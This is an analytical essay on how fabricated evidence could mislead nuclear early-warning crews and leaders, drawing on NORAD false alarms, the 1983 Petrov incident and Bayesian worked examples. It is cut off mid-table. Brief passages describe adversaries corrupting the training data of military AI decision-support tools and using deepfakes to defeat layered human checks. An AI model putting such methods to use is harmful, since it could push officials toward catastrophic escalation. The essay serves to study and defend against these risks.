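# Synthetic deception and human judgement in military warning and decision systems

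## How a warning becomes a military decision

An early warning system is the set of satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to the people who must respond. The United States built its first in the 1950s, when it feared Soviet bombers, and ever since, the person who decides how to respond has been unable to see the attack directly. A president hears a voice on a secure line, or a ship's captain looks at a symbol on a screen, and has minutes to judge whether the threat is real. Synthetic deception is the use of fabricated text, images, voices or sensor signals to mislead that judgement. It matters more as software makes fabrication easier and as armed forces add similar software to their own analysis.

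Accounts of past incidents often confuse the different origins of false warnings. In deliberate deception, someone makes or sends false information so that the recipient will believe it. In an accident, people introduce false information without intending to mislead anyone. In a machine error, a sensor, chip or program misreads a genuine input or develops a fault. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) give an example of each in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered. In 1979 somebody loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the live warning system (an accident). In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused displays to show a Soviet attack (a machine error). A hacker might one day inject false data (deliberate deception), which they treat as a risk, not a past event. All three could look alike to the crew on watch, because each appears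 as the same kind of symbol on the same display.

### From the satellite to the conference call

The United States handles warnings and orders through its nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, NC3 comprises 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Much of the public detail about the US warning procedure comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines the instruction point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that newer rules and equipment may have replaced parts of it.

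STRATCOM divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from the background. Infrared satellites register the heat of a missile's engines, and operators at Buckley in Colorado turn the readings into event reports. Even in an uneventful shift they see six to 20 missiles, according to Hayes. The aurora, solar glare and satellites already in orbit can all resemble a launch. Operators can adjust how often such things trigger a report, but STRATCOM concedes that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Discrimination means analysing where a missile came from and where it is heading, to separate threats from everything else. Notification passes the result to command centres, by computer link or by voice.

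Ground radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain supply the next piece of evidence. They cannot detect a missile below their horizon, so their evidence arrives later than the satellites'. Waiting for it allows a check that American officials call dual phenomenology. Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, must both report an attack on the United States before officials treat the signals as a viable threat. The idea is that whatever fools one kind of sensor should not fool the other. For example, sunlight on clouds gives a radar nothing to track, but it can look like a launch to an infrared satellite. This happened in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, a machine error that Messmer (2025) describes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*.

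A single sensor's error can prompt people to act. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, and officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

Such a conference is a call among command posts, and it comes partway through the handling of a warning. First, crews at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, judge the initial report. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account, describes the NORAD command director contacting sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon's command centre opens a Missile Display Conference. The director then tells the conference whether the launch threatens North America. Analysts estimate the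 size of the possible attack, and they also consider the international situation when they judge how likely the warning is to be false.

If the threat still appears real, the calls escalate. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), by a former Pentagon space adviser who is not the Hayes of the STRATCOM analysis, describes missile attack conferences that coordinate a response as the indications grow stronger, and a final round that oversees the sending of orders. The president joins only in the most serious cases, and officers can end a call at any level once they establish that the warning was false. Most calls end at the lower levels. Hayes reproduces figures from a 1985 thesis on the early 1980s, when routine display conferences had more than doubled since the late 1970s and conferences to evaluate a possible threat had risen fourfold, but only six events went as far as a threat assessment conference.

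Chambers and colleagues find this record reassuring because, they write, officers correctly identified every past false missile warning before it became a launch decision for a president. Hayes is less comfortable. He is struck by how often STRATCOM demands "unambiguous" information, and he thinks it misleading, perhaps delusional, to base procedures on an expectation that real events seldom meet. The record is also limited as evidence about deliberate fakes, because the false alarms that Chambers and colleagues name were an accident and a machine error. Nobody was trying to maintain the false picture while officers checked it.

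### The president's minutes

Published figures cover the whole process and its last step, but far fewer cover the steps in between. STRATCOM scores its regional warning units on ten measures, but it blacked out the list. Hayes believes the measures include how long it takes to obtain the second kind of sensor evidence and how much time remains before impact. The available figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on command and control of nuclear forces, from Hays, and from Chambers and colleagues.

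| Situation | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile fired from Russia at the United States | About 30 minutes of flight | Congressional Research Service |
| Intercontinental attack generally | 15 to 30 minutes of warning | Hays |
| Missile fired from a submarine near US shores | About half the flight time from Russia | Congressional Research Service |
| Regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missile | "Only minutes" | Hays |
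| The president's own decision, if the aim is to fire before the missiles land | Under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Response after an enemy uses nuclear weapons in a regional war | Hours to a few days | Chambers and colleagues |

The ten-minute figure is outside analysts' estimate of the time left for the president to decide after allowing for every other step, so a delay in any earlier step leaves less time. A president who took ten minutes to decide how to respond to a submarine-launched missile would have about five minutes left for detection, assessment, communication and the mechanical work of launching.

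In that time the president must absorb a briefing and choose. No general, admiral or defence secretary can order nuclear use in his place, as the chairman reminded the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017). A military aide stays close to him, carrying the plans and communications equipment. The briefing would probably come by voice or video call. Chambers and colleagues judged this inferior to the computer models that help presidents respond to hurricanes, and reported that the Air Force was leading work on a better display. They also found that most of his likely advisers have had minimal exposure to the process. If he orders a strike, he proves his identity with codes on a card, and the Pentagon's command centre sends an encrypted order.

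The president can launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it lands, or he can wait. Hays separates launch on tactical warning (firing once officers have confirmed a large attack) from launch under attack (firing after the first detonations) and from riding out the attack and answering later. Chambers and colleagues treat the first two labels as names for one option and prefer the term "employ before destruction". They say successive administrations have kept this option but made it policy not to rely on it. Hays says Washington deliberately leaves its intentions unclear to keep an attacker guessing. Both accounts can be true, since a government can keep an option it does not rely on and decline to say when it would use it.

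The case for firing quickly rests almost entirely on missiles in silos, which cannot move. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes the resulting dispute. Critics say that the president's sole authority, together with the option to launch on a warning, creates the greatest risk of miscalculation. Defenders answer that enough American forces would survive an attack and that nothing obliges a president to launch. If the submarines survive, a president who waits for the first detonation loses silos but can still retaliate, whereas firing on a false warning starts a nuclear war with missiles that, as Hays notes, nobody can disable after launch. The argument for waiting is weakest when the attack seems aimed at the president or the command network, because he may doubt that he could give an order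 later. Chambers and colleagues call an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

A president could act on a false warning, or could distrust a true one and do nothing while an enemy prepares further strikes. A deceiver could therefore gain by making a false attack look real or a real one look false.

### Russia and the other nuclear states

Far less is public about Russia. American land-based missiles would presumably take about the same half hour to reach it, since the distance is the same. The Soviet warning chain of 1983 ran through a duty officer, who withheld a report. The Soviet Union also had Perimeter, a system that Western writers call Dead Hand. By most descriptions, it could get a launch order out after an attack had killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, mentions it in ChinaTalk's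 *Nukes and AI* as an early example of automation in this field. Outsiders know only from unofficial accounts how automatic it is and who would switch it on.

The public part of Britain's arrangement is that the prime minister writes "letters of last resort", which tell the captains of its missile submarines what to do if they lose all communications. There is no public equivalent of the STRATCOM instruction for China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Hayes published his analysis partly because he hoped other nuclear states would begin to share their procedures. Until they do, estimates of the time available to leaders in those countries rest mainly on geography and missile speed. For neighbours such as India and Pakistan, the estimate is a few minutes.

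### Faster and more ordinary warnings

Commanders of American forces overseas, who face short-range missiles, accept more false reports in return for the fastest possible warning. STRATCOM calls this "assured" warning. Under the 2011 instruction, ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan took satellite data directly. An operator who sees a launch opens a conference call, names the country it came from and, where local rules require it, the areas at risk. The central Missile Warning Center then sends a summary that gives the worst case and flags any reports it knows to be false. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a report goes out. In a crisis the site commander may cut this to one, which removes the safeguard against accidental release when a false report could do the most harm.

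Hayes worries about the link between this fast system and the strategic one because they share satellites and ground stations. He recalls that in the 1980s experts took some comfort from loosely connected regional commands, where they expected an error at the edge to fade before it reached the centre. His impression is that today's more centralised system could amplify such an error within seconds or minutes. He gives no measured rate for this, and the data needed to calculate one are not public.

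Air defence allows even less time. American Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003, although human operators were in the loop. Messmer cites the case as a false positive, which makes it a machine error that the operators did not stop.

On a warship, every step from warning to decision happens in one room. The combat centre collects radar tracks and radio traffic, a few officers assess them, and the captain decides whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. Decisions about boarding a ship are slower. Suppose a captain receives an intelligence report that a freighter is carrying missile parts, and she has several hours to decide whether to send a boarding party. She cannot see into the hold, just as a president cannot see a distant launch site, and the report may rest on a single forged document.

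### Where false information can enter

Sensor data is the most direct route for deception. An adversary may send a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine (spoofing) or insert false data into the warning computers. In either case, the crew sees a detection at the start of the warning process. Hays lists decoys, atmospheric effects and false alarms caused by cyber attack among the things that software must distinguish from real launches. The atmospheric effects produce machine errors, and the other two are deliberate.

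Public material affects how analysts understand the international situation, which they consider when they judge a warning. STRATCOM expects the earliest warning, hours or days before any launch, to come from intelligence sources, and some intelligence comes from news, social media and commercial satellite images (open-source intelligence). A deepfake is synthetic audio or video of a real person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes and fabricated news reports do not change radar data, but a convincing deepfake of a leader announcing mobilisation could change how analysts interpret the same radar track.

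A message sent directly to one person, such as a forged order or a call in a familiar voice to someone with the authority to act, can bypass the analysts. American procedure relies heavily on speech, including for the president's briefing and the regional launch reports. If data lines fail, sensor crews also report to the warning centre verbally in set formats. Secure lines, scripts and codes protect the formal calls, but Chambers and colleagues note that a president may prefer to consult a few trusted advisers informally. An informal call would presumably have fewer of these protections.

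The military's own analysis software is the newest place where deception, accident and machine error can enter the warning process. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early warning systems are partly automated but still depend on people to interpret the results. That division of work is shifting. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a program to filter out false missile tracks by their speed, shape and altitude. Such decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions, while a person formally decides. They might catch sensor errors, but they can also add their own. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023),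 a study for the State Department, lists adversary action against AI systems, flawed training data, operators' trust in the machine and compressed decision time among the dangers. An adversary can corrupt the data from which a model learns, staff can load the wrong file, and a model can misinterpret a situation unlike any in its training. Messmer thinks nuclear crises are prone to this last failure, because so few have occurred that there is little training data.

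## How fabricated evidence distorts a reasoned judgement

A warning rarely proves that an attack is under way. It makes an attack more likely, and how much more depends on how often the same warning would appear if nothing were happening. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate the increase. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) describes how British codebreakers used the then-new Bayesian methods in 1942 to protect Atlantic convoys from U-boats. Fakes do much of their harm by raising one term in Bayes' rule, the rate at which such evidence appears without an attack.

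### Bayes' rule and a worked example

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is:

**odds of attack after the evidence = odds of attack before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, or prior, which is how likely an attack is before anyone considers the present evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the attack is real divided by its probability if the attack is not real. Evidence that is equally probable in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio below 1 makes an attack less likely. The probability of an attack is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

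In this example, which uses invented figures, the chance of an attack beginning in any half-hour interval is 1 in a million. An alarm sounds in 95% of attacks and in 1 of every 10,000 intervals with no attack. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.0001, or 9,500, so the alarm raises the odds of an attack from about one in a million to 0.0095, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

In 100 million intervals there would be 100 attacks, and the alarm would catch 95 of them. It would also sound about 10,000 times when there was no attack, so even with an alarm this good, only about 1% of warnings would be real.

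If a crisis raises the base rate to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm implies about a 90% chance of attack. A forger can exploit this without access to any sensor. A fake announcement of mobilisation that moves officers from the calm base rate to the crisis one multiplies the odds they assign to an attack by a thousand before any alarm sounds. Officers do seem to reason this way. During the 1979 training-tape alert, low tension between the superpowers led to some scepticism from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

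In the calm case, analysts might also receive a video that appears to show missiles leaving their silos. If such a video would appear in 60% of real attacks and a fake one in 5% of false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 12 and the chance of attack rises to about 10%. An analyst who thinks a fake would appear in only 1 of 10,000 false alarms would use a ratio of 6,000 and put the chance of attack at about 98%.

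| Invented case | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in calm times | 0.000001 | 9,500 | 0.0095 | 0.9% |
| Alarm in a crisis | 0.001 | 9,500 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Calm alarm, then a video; fakes in 5% of false alarms | 0.0095 | 12 | 0.114 | 10% |
| Calm alarm, then a video; fakes in 1 of 10,000 false alarms | 0.0095 | 6,000 | 57 | 98% |

The last two rows describe the same video. The analysts can agree on everything it shows and still differ by 88 percentage points because they disagree about how often a forger would supply such a video. An analyst trained when convincing fakes were rare and expensive may still assume the old rate.

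### What the record of false alarms can tell us

Nuclear war has no base rate to look up, because there are no past cases to count. *What Are the Odds* (2013) starts from the resulting problem that data on its probability are scarce and classical statistics work poorly. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability as a degree of belief and cautions that a small evidence base makes the figures "fuzzy".

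False alarms are easier to count, at least for one period. After two false alerts in June 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American warning system for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), gives how often officers convened each kind of warning conference.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
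|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences came to about seven a day. Sensors had picked up a real physical event, or crews had repositioned the sensors and expected odd readings. Very few of these were alarms in any ordinary sense, so the total of 3,703, taken alone, exaggerates the danger. The 147 conferences on possible threats are the better measure. Four conferences went further. The Mount Hebo radar error, the 1979 test scenario and the faulty chip of 1980 prompted three of them. The fourth, in March 1980, concerned real missiles. Soviet crews on a training exercise had fired four from a submarine near the Kuril Islands, and the projected path of one looked unusual.

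NORAD officers also told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, though nobody had kept records before June 1980. The hypothetical alarm above would sound falsely a little under twice a year, which is close to their estimate for faults of that kind. Reports that called for a threat evaluation were far more common, occurring in about one of every 180 half-hours. Evidence that appears this often by chance has a likelihood ratio below 180, however alarming it looks on the screen.

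None of the 147 events was an attack, which is reassuring but doesn't distinguish a base rate of one in a million from much higher rates. By a standard rule of thumb, zero cases in 147 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 2%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly argues that the Cold War's lack of escalation to nuclear war reflects successful de-escalation and doesn't prove that the risk was low. It lists AI-generated disinformation among the things that could make de-escalation harder, and better early warning among those that could help.

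### Two sources with one cause

The likelihood ratios of two sources can be multiplied only if the sources err independently. If two alarms of the invented kind did so, both sounding together would raise the odds of attack from one in a million to about 90 to 1, a 99% chance. But if the second alarm takes its data from the same computer as the first, a fault that sets off one will also set off the other. Once the first has sounded, the second will sound whether or not there is an attack, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of attack stays at 0.9%.

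Even a small shared fault can greatly weaken the evidence from a second alarm. Suppose the two alarms are independent except for a common fault that causes 1% of the first alarm's false reports. The second alarm will then repeat at least 1 in 100 of those false reports, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the two were independent. Its likelihood ratio falls from 9,500 to about 94, and the chance of attack when both alarms sound falls from 99% to 47%. Adding a third or a tenth display that shares the fault barely helps. All the displays after the first can together raise the odds of attack by at most one divided by the fraction of the first alarm's false reports that the fault causes, which here is a factor of 100.

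The faulty chip of June 1980 was a common cause of this type, since it put false launches on displays at more than one command post. The numbers it sent were random and therefore inconsistent, which helped officers recognise the warnings as false, but a forger would make sure the numbers matched.

A forger can be the common cause behind several sources that seem independent, and can choose which sources those are. The analyst who arrived at 98% assumed that fakes accompany only 1 in 10,000 false alarms. If just 1% of false alarms are caused by someone who also releases a video, his likelihood ratio falls from 6,000 to about 60 and his estimate from 98% to about 36%. Likewise, ten accounts that post the footage and three news sites that quote them look like 13 confirmations but should count as one.

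Blum and Paté-Cornell's model for intelligence analysts treats dependent sources as a single source and gives it a credibility score, which the analyst revises with each new signal. If a source turns out to have lied, the analyst must go back to its first report and recalculate everything since. Blum and Paté-Cornell admit that the method can fail when nobody knows where a signal came from. The analyst then has to assume that the unknown source is a separate one, which they call "possibly a dubious assumption". An analyst who received anonymous footage in a crisis would face this problem.

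### When the odds justify acting

A chance of attack doesn't by itself settle what to do. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *W* the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is one, each measured against having made the right choice. Acting carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Holding back carries an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

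*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

and dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) × *M* gives

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

The left side is the odds of attack, so a decision-maker should act once those odds exceed the loss from acting wrongly divided by the loss from failing to act. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* derives a test of this kind, which combines the base rate with the detection and false-alarm rates to minimize risk.

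The odds of a real attack needed to justify acting depend on the action. If starting bombers' engines for nothing is a thousandth as bad as losing the bombers on the ground, the threshold is 0.001. The single alarm in a calm period, with odds of 0.0095, exceeds it, so preparing the aircraft is sensible even though the alarm is 99% likely to be false. A leader who thinks that starting a nuclear war by mistake is ten times as bad as holding fire through a real attack needs odds of 10 to 1 to fire missiles. The crisis alarm, at 9.5 to 1, falls just short. The calm-period alarm with a video, correctly assessed, falls short by a factor of nearly 90, but an analyst who underestimates forgers would put the odds at 57 to 1 and advise firing.

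This arithmetic is a limited guide for real leaders because its inputs are guesses, and doubling one of them would push the crisis alarm over the threshold. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for another signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell include it by comparing an alert now with an alert later, given how much notice a response needs. Their analyst often has time to wait, but a president with under ten minutes usually doesn't. According to RAND, leaders in a crisis are also generally assumed to be more disposed to launch on an apparent attack.

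Officers can guard against fakes by trusting evidence less, but they may then miss real attacks. An officer loses little by treating any anonymous video as worthless, with a likelihood ratio of 1. If he treats the alarm the same way, the odds of an attack stay at the base rate and he will miss every real one. A milder rule is to act only if both the alarm and a video appear. On the invented figures, this would miss 43% of real attacks, because 40% of them produce no video, whereas acting on the alarm alone would miss 5%. This is how the liar's dividend, the advantage gained by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, arises in a warning centre.

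American officials had the same worry in 1980. In a declassified memo held by the National Security Archive, apparently from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, the writer was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who had been so good at spotting bad data could have handled a real attack that arrived just after it, but they left the question open. An attacker could deliberately plant bad data just before a real attack.

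Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio. American analysts last attributed a radio signal to Japan's carrier force on 26 November 1941, then heard nothing until the attack on Pearl Harbor. Some reports during that period noted "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters". The silence was deliberate concealment, and an analyst could have asked how likely it would be if the fleet were heading for Hawaii. An American study from that March had warned that a raiding force might arrive there without notice from intelligence. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the silence carries considerable information. They wrote with hindsight, and they say only that the reasoning may have helped.

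### The alarm of 26 September 1983

The best-known false alarm of the Cold War, a machine error, came when the Soviet base rate for a nuclear attack was unusually high. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, defined the agency's "main objective" from 1981 as not missing preparations for a nuclear strike. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Colonel General Ivan Yesin, who worked on medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse* that the Pershing IIs could reach Moscow in six to eight minutes.

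Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year. Ground radars gave Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and satellites might extend this to 30.

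In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches and changed the alert from a launch to a missile strike.

Petrov gave different reasons for his doubt in different accounts. He told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously clear, because the target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he wasn't sure this was possible in the circumstances. He also asked a separate group of operators, who had seen no missiles, although his orders were to rely on the computer. Elsewhere he gave an often repeated reason, which the Arms Control Association quotes as "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Russia Matters adds that ground radars had found no sign of an attack.

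In terms of Bayes' rule, Petrov was asking how often a real attack would produce a warning like this one. A surprise attack with five missiles would be very strange, while a malfunction that showed five was quite possible, so the small number had a likelihood ratio below 1 and lowered the odds of a real attack. The 28 successful checks added little if, as seems likely, they all examined the same satellite signal. Petrov was still uncertain. Thirty years later he put the odds at 50-50, and he waited 23 minutes before he knew that nothing had been fired.

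Many accounts misstate what Petrov reported. The BBC article first says he decided not to tell his superiors, then describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) and Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) also say he kept the alarm to himself. Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the 2000 article, corrects this on the website Russian Nuclear Forces (2022). In his account, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov called to insist that it was false. That fits Petrov's description of the call and the 2000 article's observation that headquarters seemed to be ringing him for more information. It also changes the lesson of the story, because Petrov gave his superiors a human judgement to weigh against the machine's, which is much more useful than silence.

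Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues calculated that a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, and out into space would have met the sun when the alarm sounded. The designers had given the satellite a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds could have reflected sunlight directly into the sensor. The five "launches" would have been different clouds reflecting the light in turn. Forden and colleagues call this a guess, since they couldn't confirm the clouds. The best circumstantial support is that the Soviet Union appears to have begun using another satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

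### How close it came

Podvig praises Petrov's decision but does not believe that it averted a war. He argues that the Soviet Union never planned to launch on warning, that its geography made doing so impossible, and that its forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He adds that at least three command centres were above Petrov's, and somebody in them would certainly have recognised the error. At worst, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command, which would have prepared the missile forces to retaliate but not launched any missiles.

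Blair, a former American missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, argues the opposite. He writes that the Soviets followed the United States into an "accident-prone policy of launch-on-warning" (Blair, 2014). The political scientist Nathan Orlando goes further, claiming in a recent article summarised by the Russian outlet RTVI that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch.

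Yesin's interview offers some support to both sides. He admitted he was speculating when he said that Andropov would have sent the message authorising the use of nuclear weapons on news of an American launch, which sounds like launch on warning. He also said that during a NATO exercise that November the Soviets moved about half of their medium-range missile regiments into the field, instead of the usual 10% at most, so that the regiments would survive if the leadership took too long. That precaution matters most to a force that expects to be hit before it launches.

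Podvig's argument about the layers is stronger than his argument about doctrine, because it doesn't depend on knowing what a frightened leader would have done. Orlando's "almost certainly" holds only if every officer above Petrov would have believed a report of five missiles from one new satellite system. Still, Podvig himself says that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

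### What forged corroboration would have changed

Petrov doubted the alert because it showed strangely few missiles and the other operators had not confirmed it. A forger could have tried to remove these doubts by adding missiles to the screen or faking a report from the other operators, but either would have required access to Soviet warning systems. A fabricated broadcast of an American president announcing war would not have required that access, though in 1983 it would have been hard to make and to deliver to a bunker within minutes.

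Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 12 would have raised Petrov's estimate of the chance of attack from 50% to 92%. If he had believed that such evidence was almost never faked and used a ratio of 6,000, he would have reached 99.98% and might well have confirmed the alarm.

The officers above him would then have mattered a great deal, and forgery threatens Podvig's reassurance. Three command centres provide three chances to catch an error only if they don't all make the same one. A cloud reflection that caused a false alarm from one satellite didn't affect the radars or their crews. But a fake broadcast or news report can reach a duty officer, the General Staff and the political leadership at the same moment, and each may take the others' alarm as support for his own. If Podvig is right about doctrine, the result would have been a preliminary command, with missile units preparing to fire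 while American intelligence watched, though it could have been a launch if Blair is right.

The forger may be a third party. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, describes one whose disguised cyber operation against a nuclear command system leads the victim to expect a first strike from its main adversary. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would have helped little in that situation, because it concerned what the United States would do if it wanted a war.

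Forged evidence could also have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack. He already leaned towards a malfunction, and he thought he questioned the computer because he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. If he had received a forged report of a satellite fault and judged it 12 times as likely in a malfunction as in an attack, his estimated probability of an attack would have fallen from 50% to about 8%.

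## False data inside warning and tracking systems

Petrov doubted his computer, but operators cannot doubt every reading and still do their jobs, so they usually have to trust the display. A crew can ask who made an anonymous video and why, but a missile count has no visible author and looks the same whether it came from the heat of a rocket engine, a line in a training script or a faulty circuit. Officers who judge the count by the quality of the satellites overlook everything between the satellites and the screen.

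In 1979, NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, ran on a computer system called 427M. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, it comprised 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. Some of the computers exchanged messages with sensors and other command posts, while others processed the warning data and produced the displays. Officers could expose false data introduced inside these computers by looking at the sensors directly, but they needed a different sensor to expose a sensor's own misreading.

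### The alert of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD tested new software on the same computers that handled live warnings. Its officers had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but were turned down for lack of funds. On 9 November, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet missile attack on its 427M computer system, and the software's output appeared on the live warning display.

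Newspapers reported that a staff member had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody established how the simulation reached the wrong screens. NORAD's commander acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the precise failure. Four months later General James Hartinger, then NORAD's commander, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The incident is still best described as an accident, since NORAD had a legitimate reason to run the simulation, but a machine error may have put it on the wrong screens.

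The fullest account from the time is a top-secret memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. In a cover note, *NORAD False Alarm*, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser recommended that the president read it (Odom, 1979). Brown explains that the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Test scenarios are meant to resemble attacks, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that this attack was false. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations convened a threat assessment conference.

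The raw sensor reports exposed the error. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no submarine-launched missiles. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's command centre received some of this information directly from the sensors, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within 60 seconds, officers at both places had noticed things that could not have been present in a real mass attack. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. Brown says the conference conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

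A sensor that detects nothing is strong evidence against an attack if officers know it is working. Suppose that working satellites and radars would all miss a 200-missile attack only once in 10,000 times. Their silence would then have a likelihood ratio of about 0.0001, enough to cancel the ratio of 9,500 from the invented alarm in the previous section. The check would have provided much weaker evidence if the satellites had also been out of service that morning, because a broken sensor is silent whether or not there is an attack.

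NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defence secretary. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. However, the Arms Control Association wrote in a fortieth-anniversary article that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but his account is the better evidence because it was written within days for a reader who could have checked it.

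The timing is harder to settle. According to the headline of another National Security Archive document collection, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. That conflicts with Brown's six minutes and with NORAD officers' statement to Senator Gary Hart that they had seen a very high probability of a false alarm almost from the start. Perhaps different posts reached different conclusions at different times. Outside analysts estimate that the president would have under ten minutes to decide, so even a six-minute delay is long.

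Brown found the episode largely reassuring. He called it "a freak incident" and argued that the system had allowed human judgement to override a computer's mistake. GAO's auditors, however, wrote that NORAD's recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in testimony four years later GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to Carter on 14 November that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the wording of the reply gratuitously insulting. He also warned that false alerts of this kind were not rare, and he was disturbed by the complacency about handling them.

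Simulated and real data mixed again on 5 March 1980, within four months of the November accident but on a much smaller scale. Engineers were testing a new west coast radar site that was not yet in service. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), the system treated one simulated target as real, and a minute later NORAD convened a missile display conference. A NORAD general was present for the test, and staff followed their procedures exactly.

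### The faulty component of June 1980

NORAD sent other command posts a continuous stream of messages to check that its lines to them were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. When a circuit in a communications computer failed, it began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and nobody acted. The second episode, on 3 June, began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time and lasted half an hour. The timings below come from another memorandum by Brown, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the details of the crews' response come from Hart and Goldwater.

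| Minutes after the first false display | What the displays showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine-launched missiles, soon 200 | SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | | SAC sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles | Crews waited in their aircraft with the engines off |
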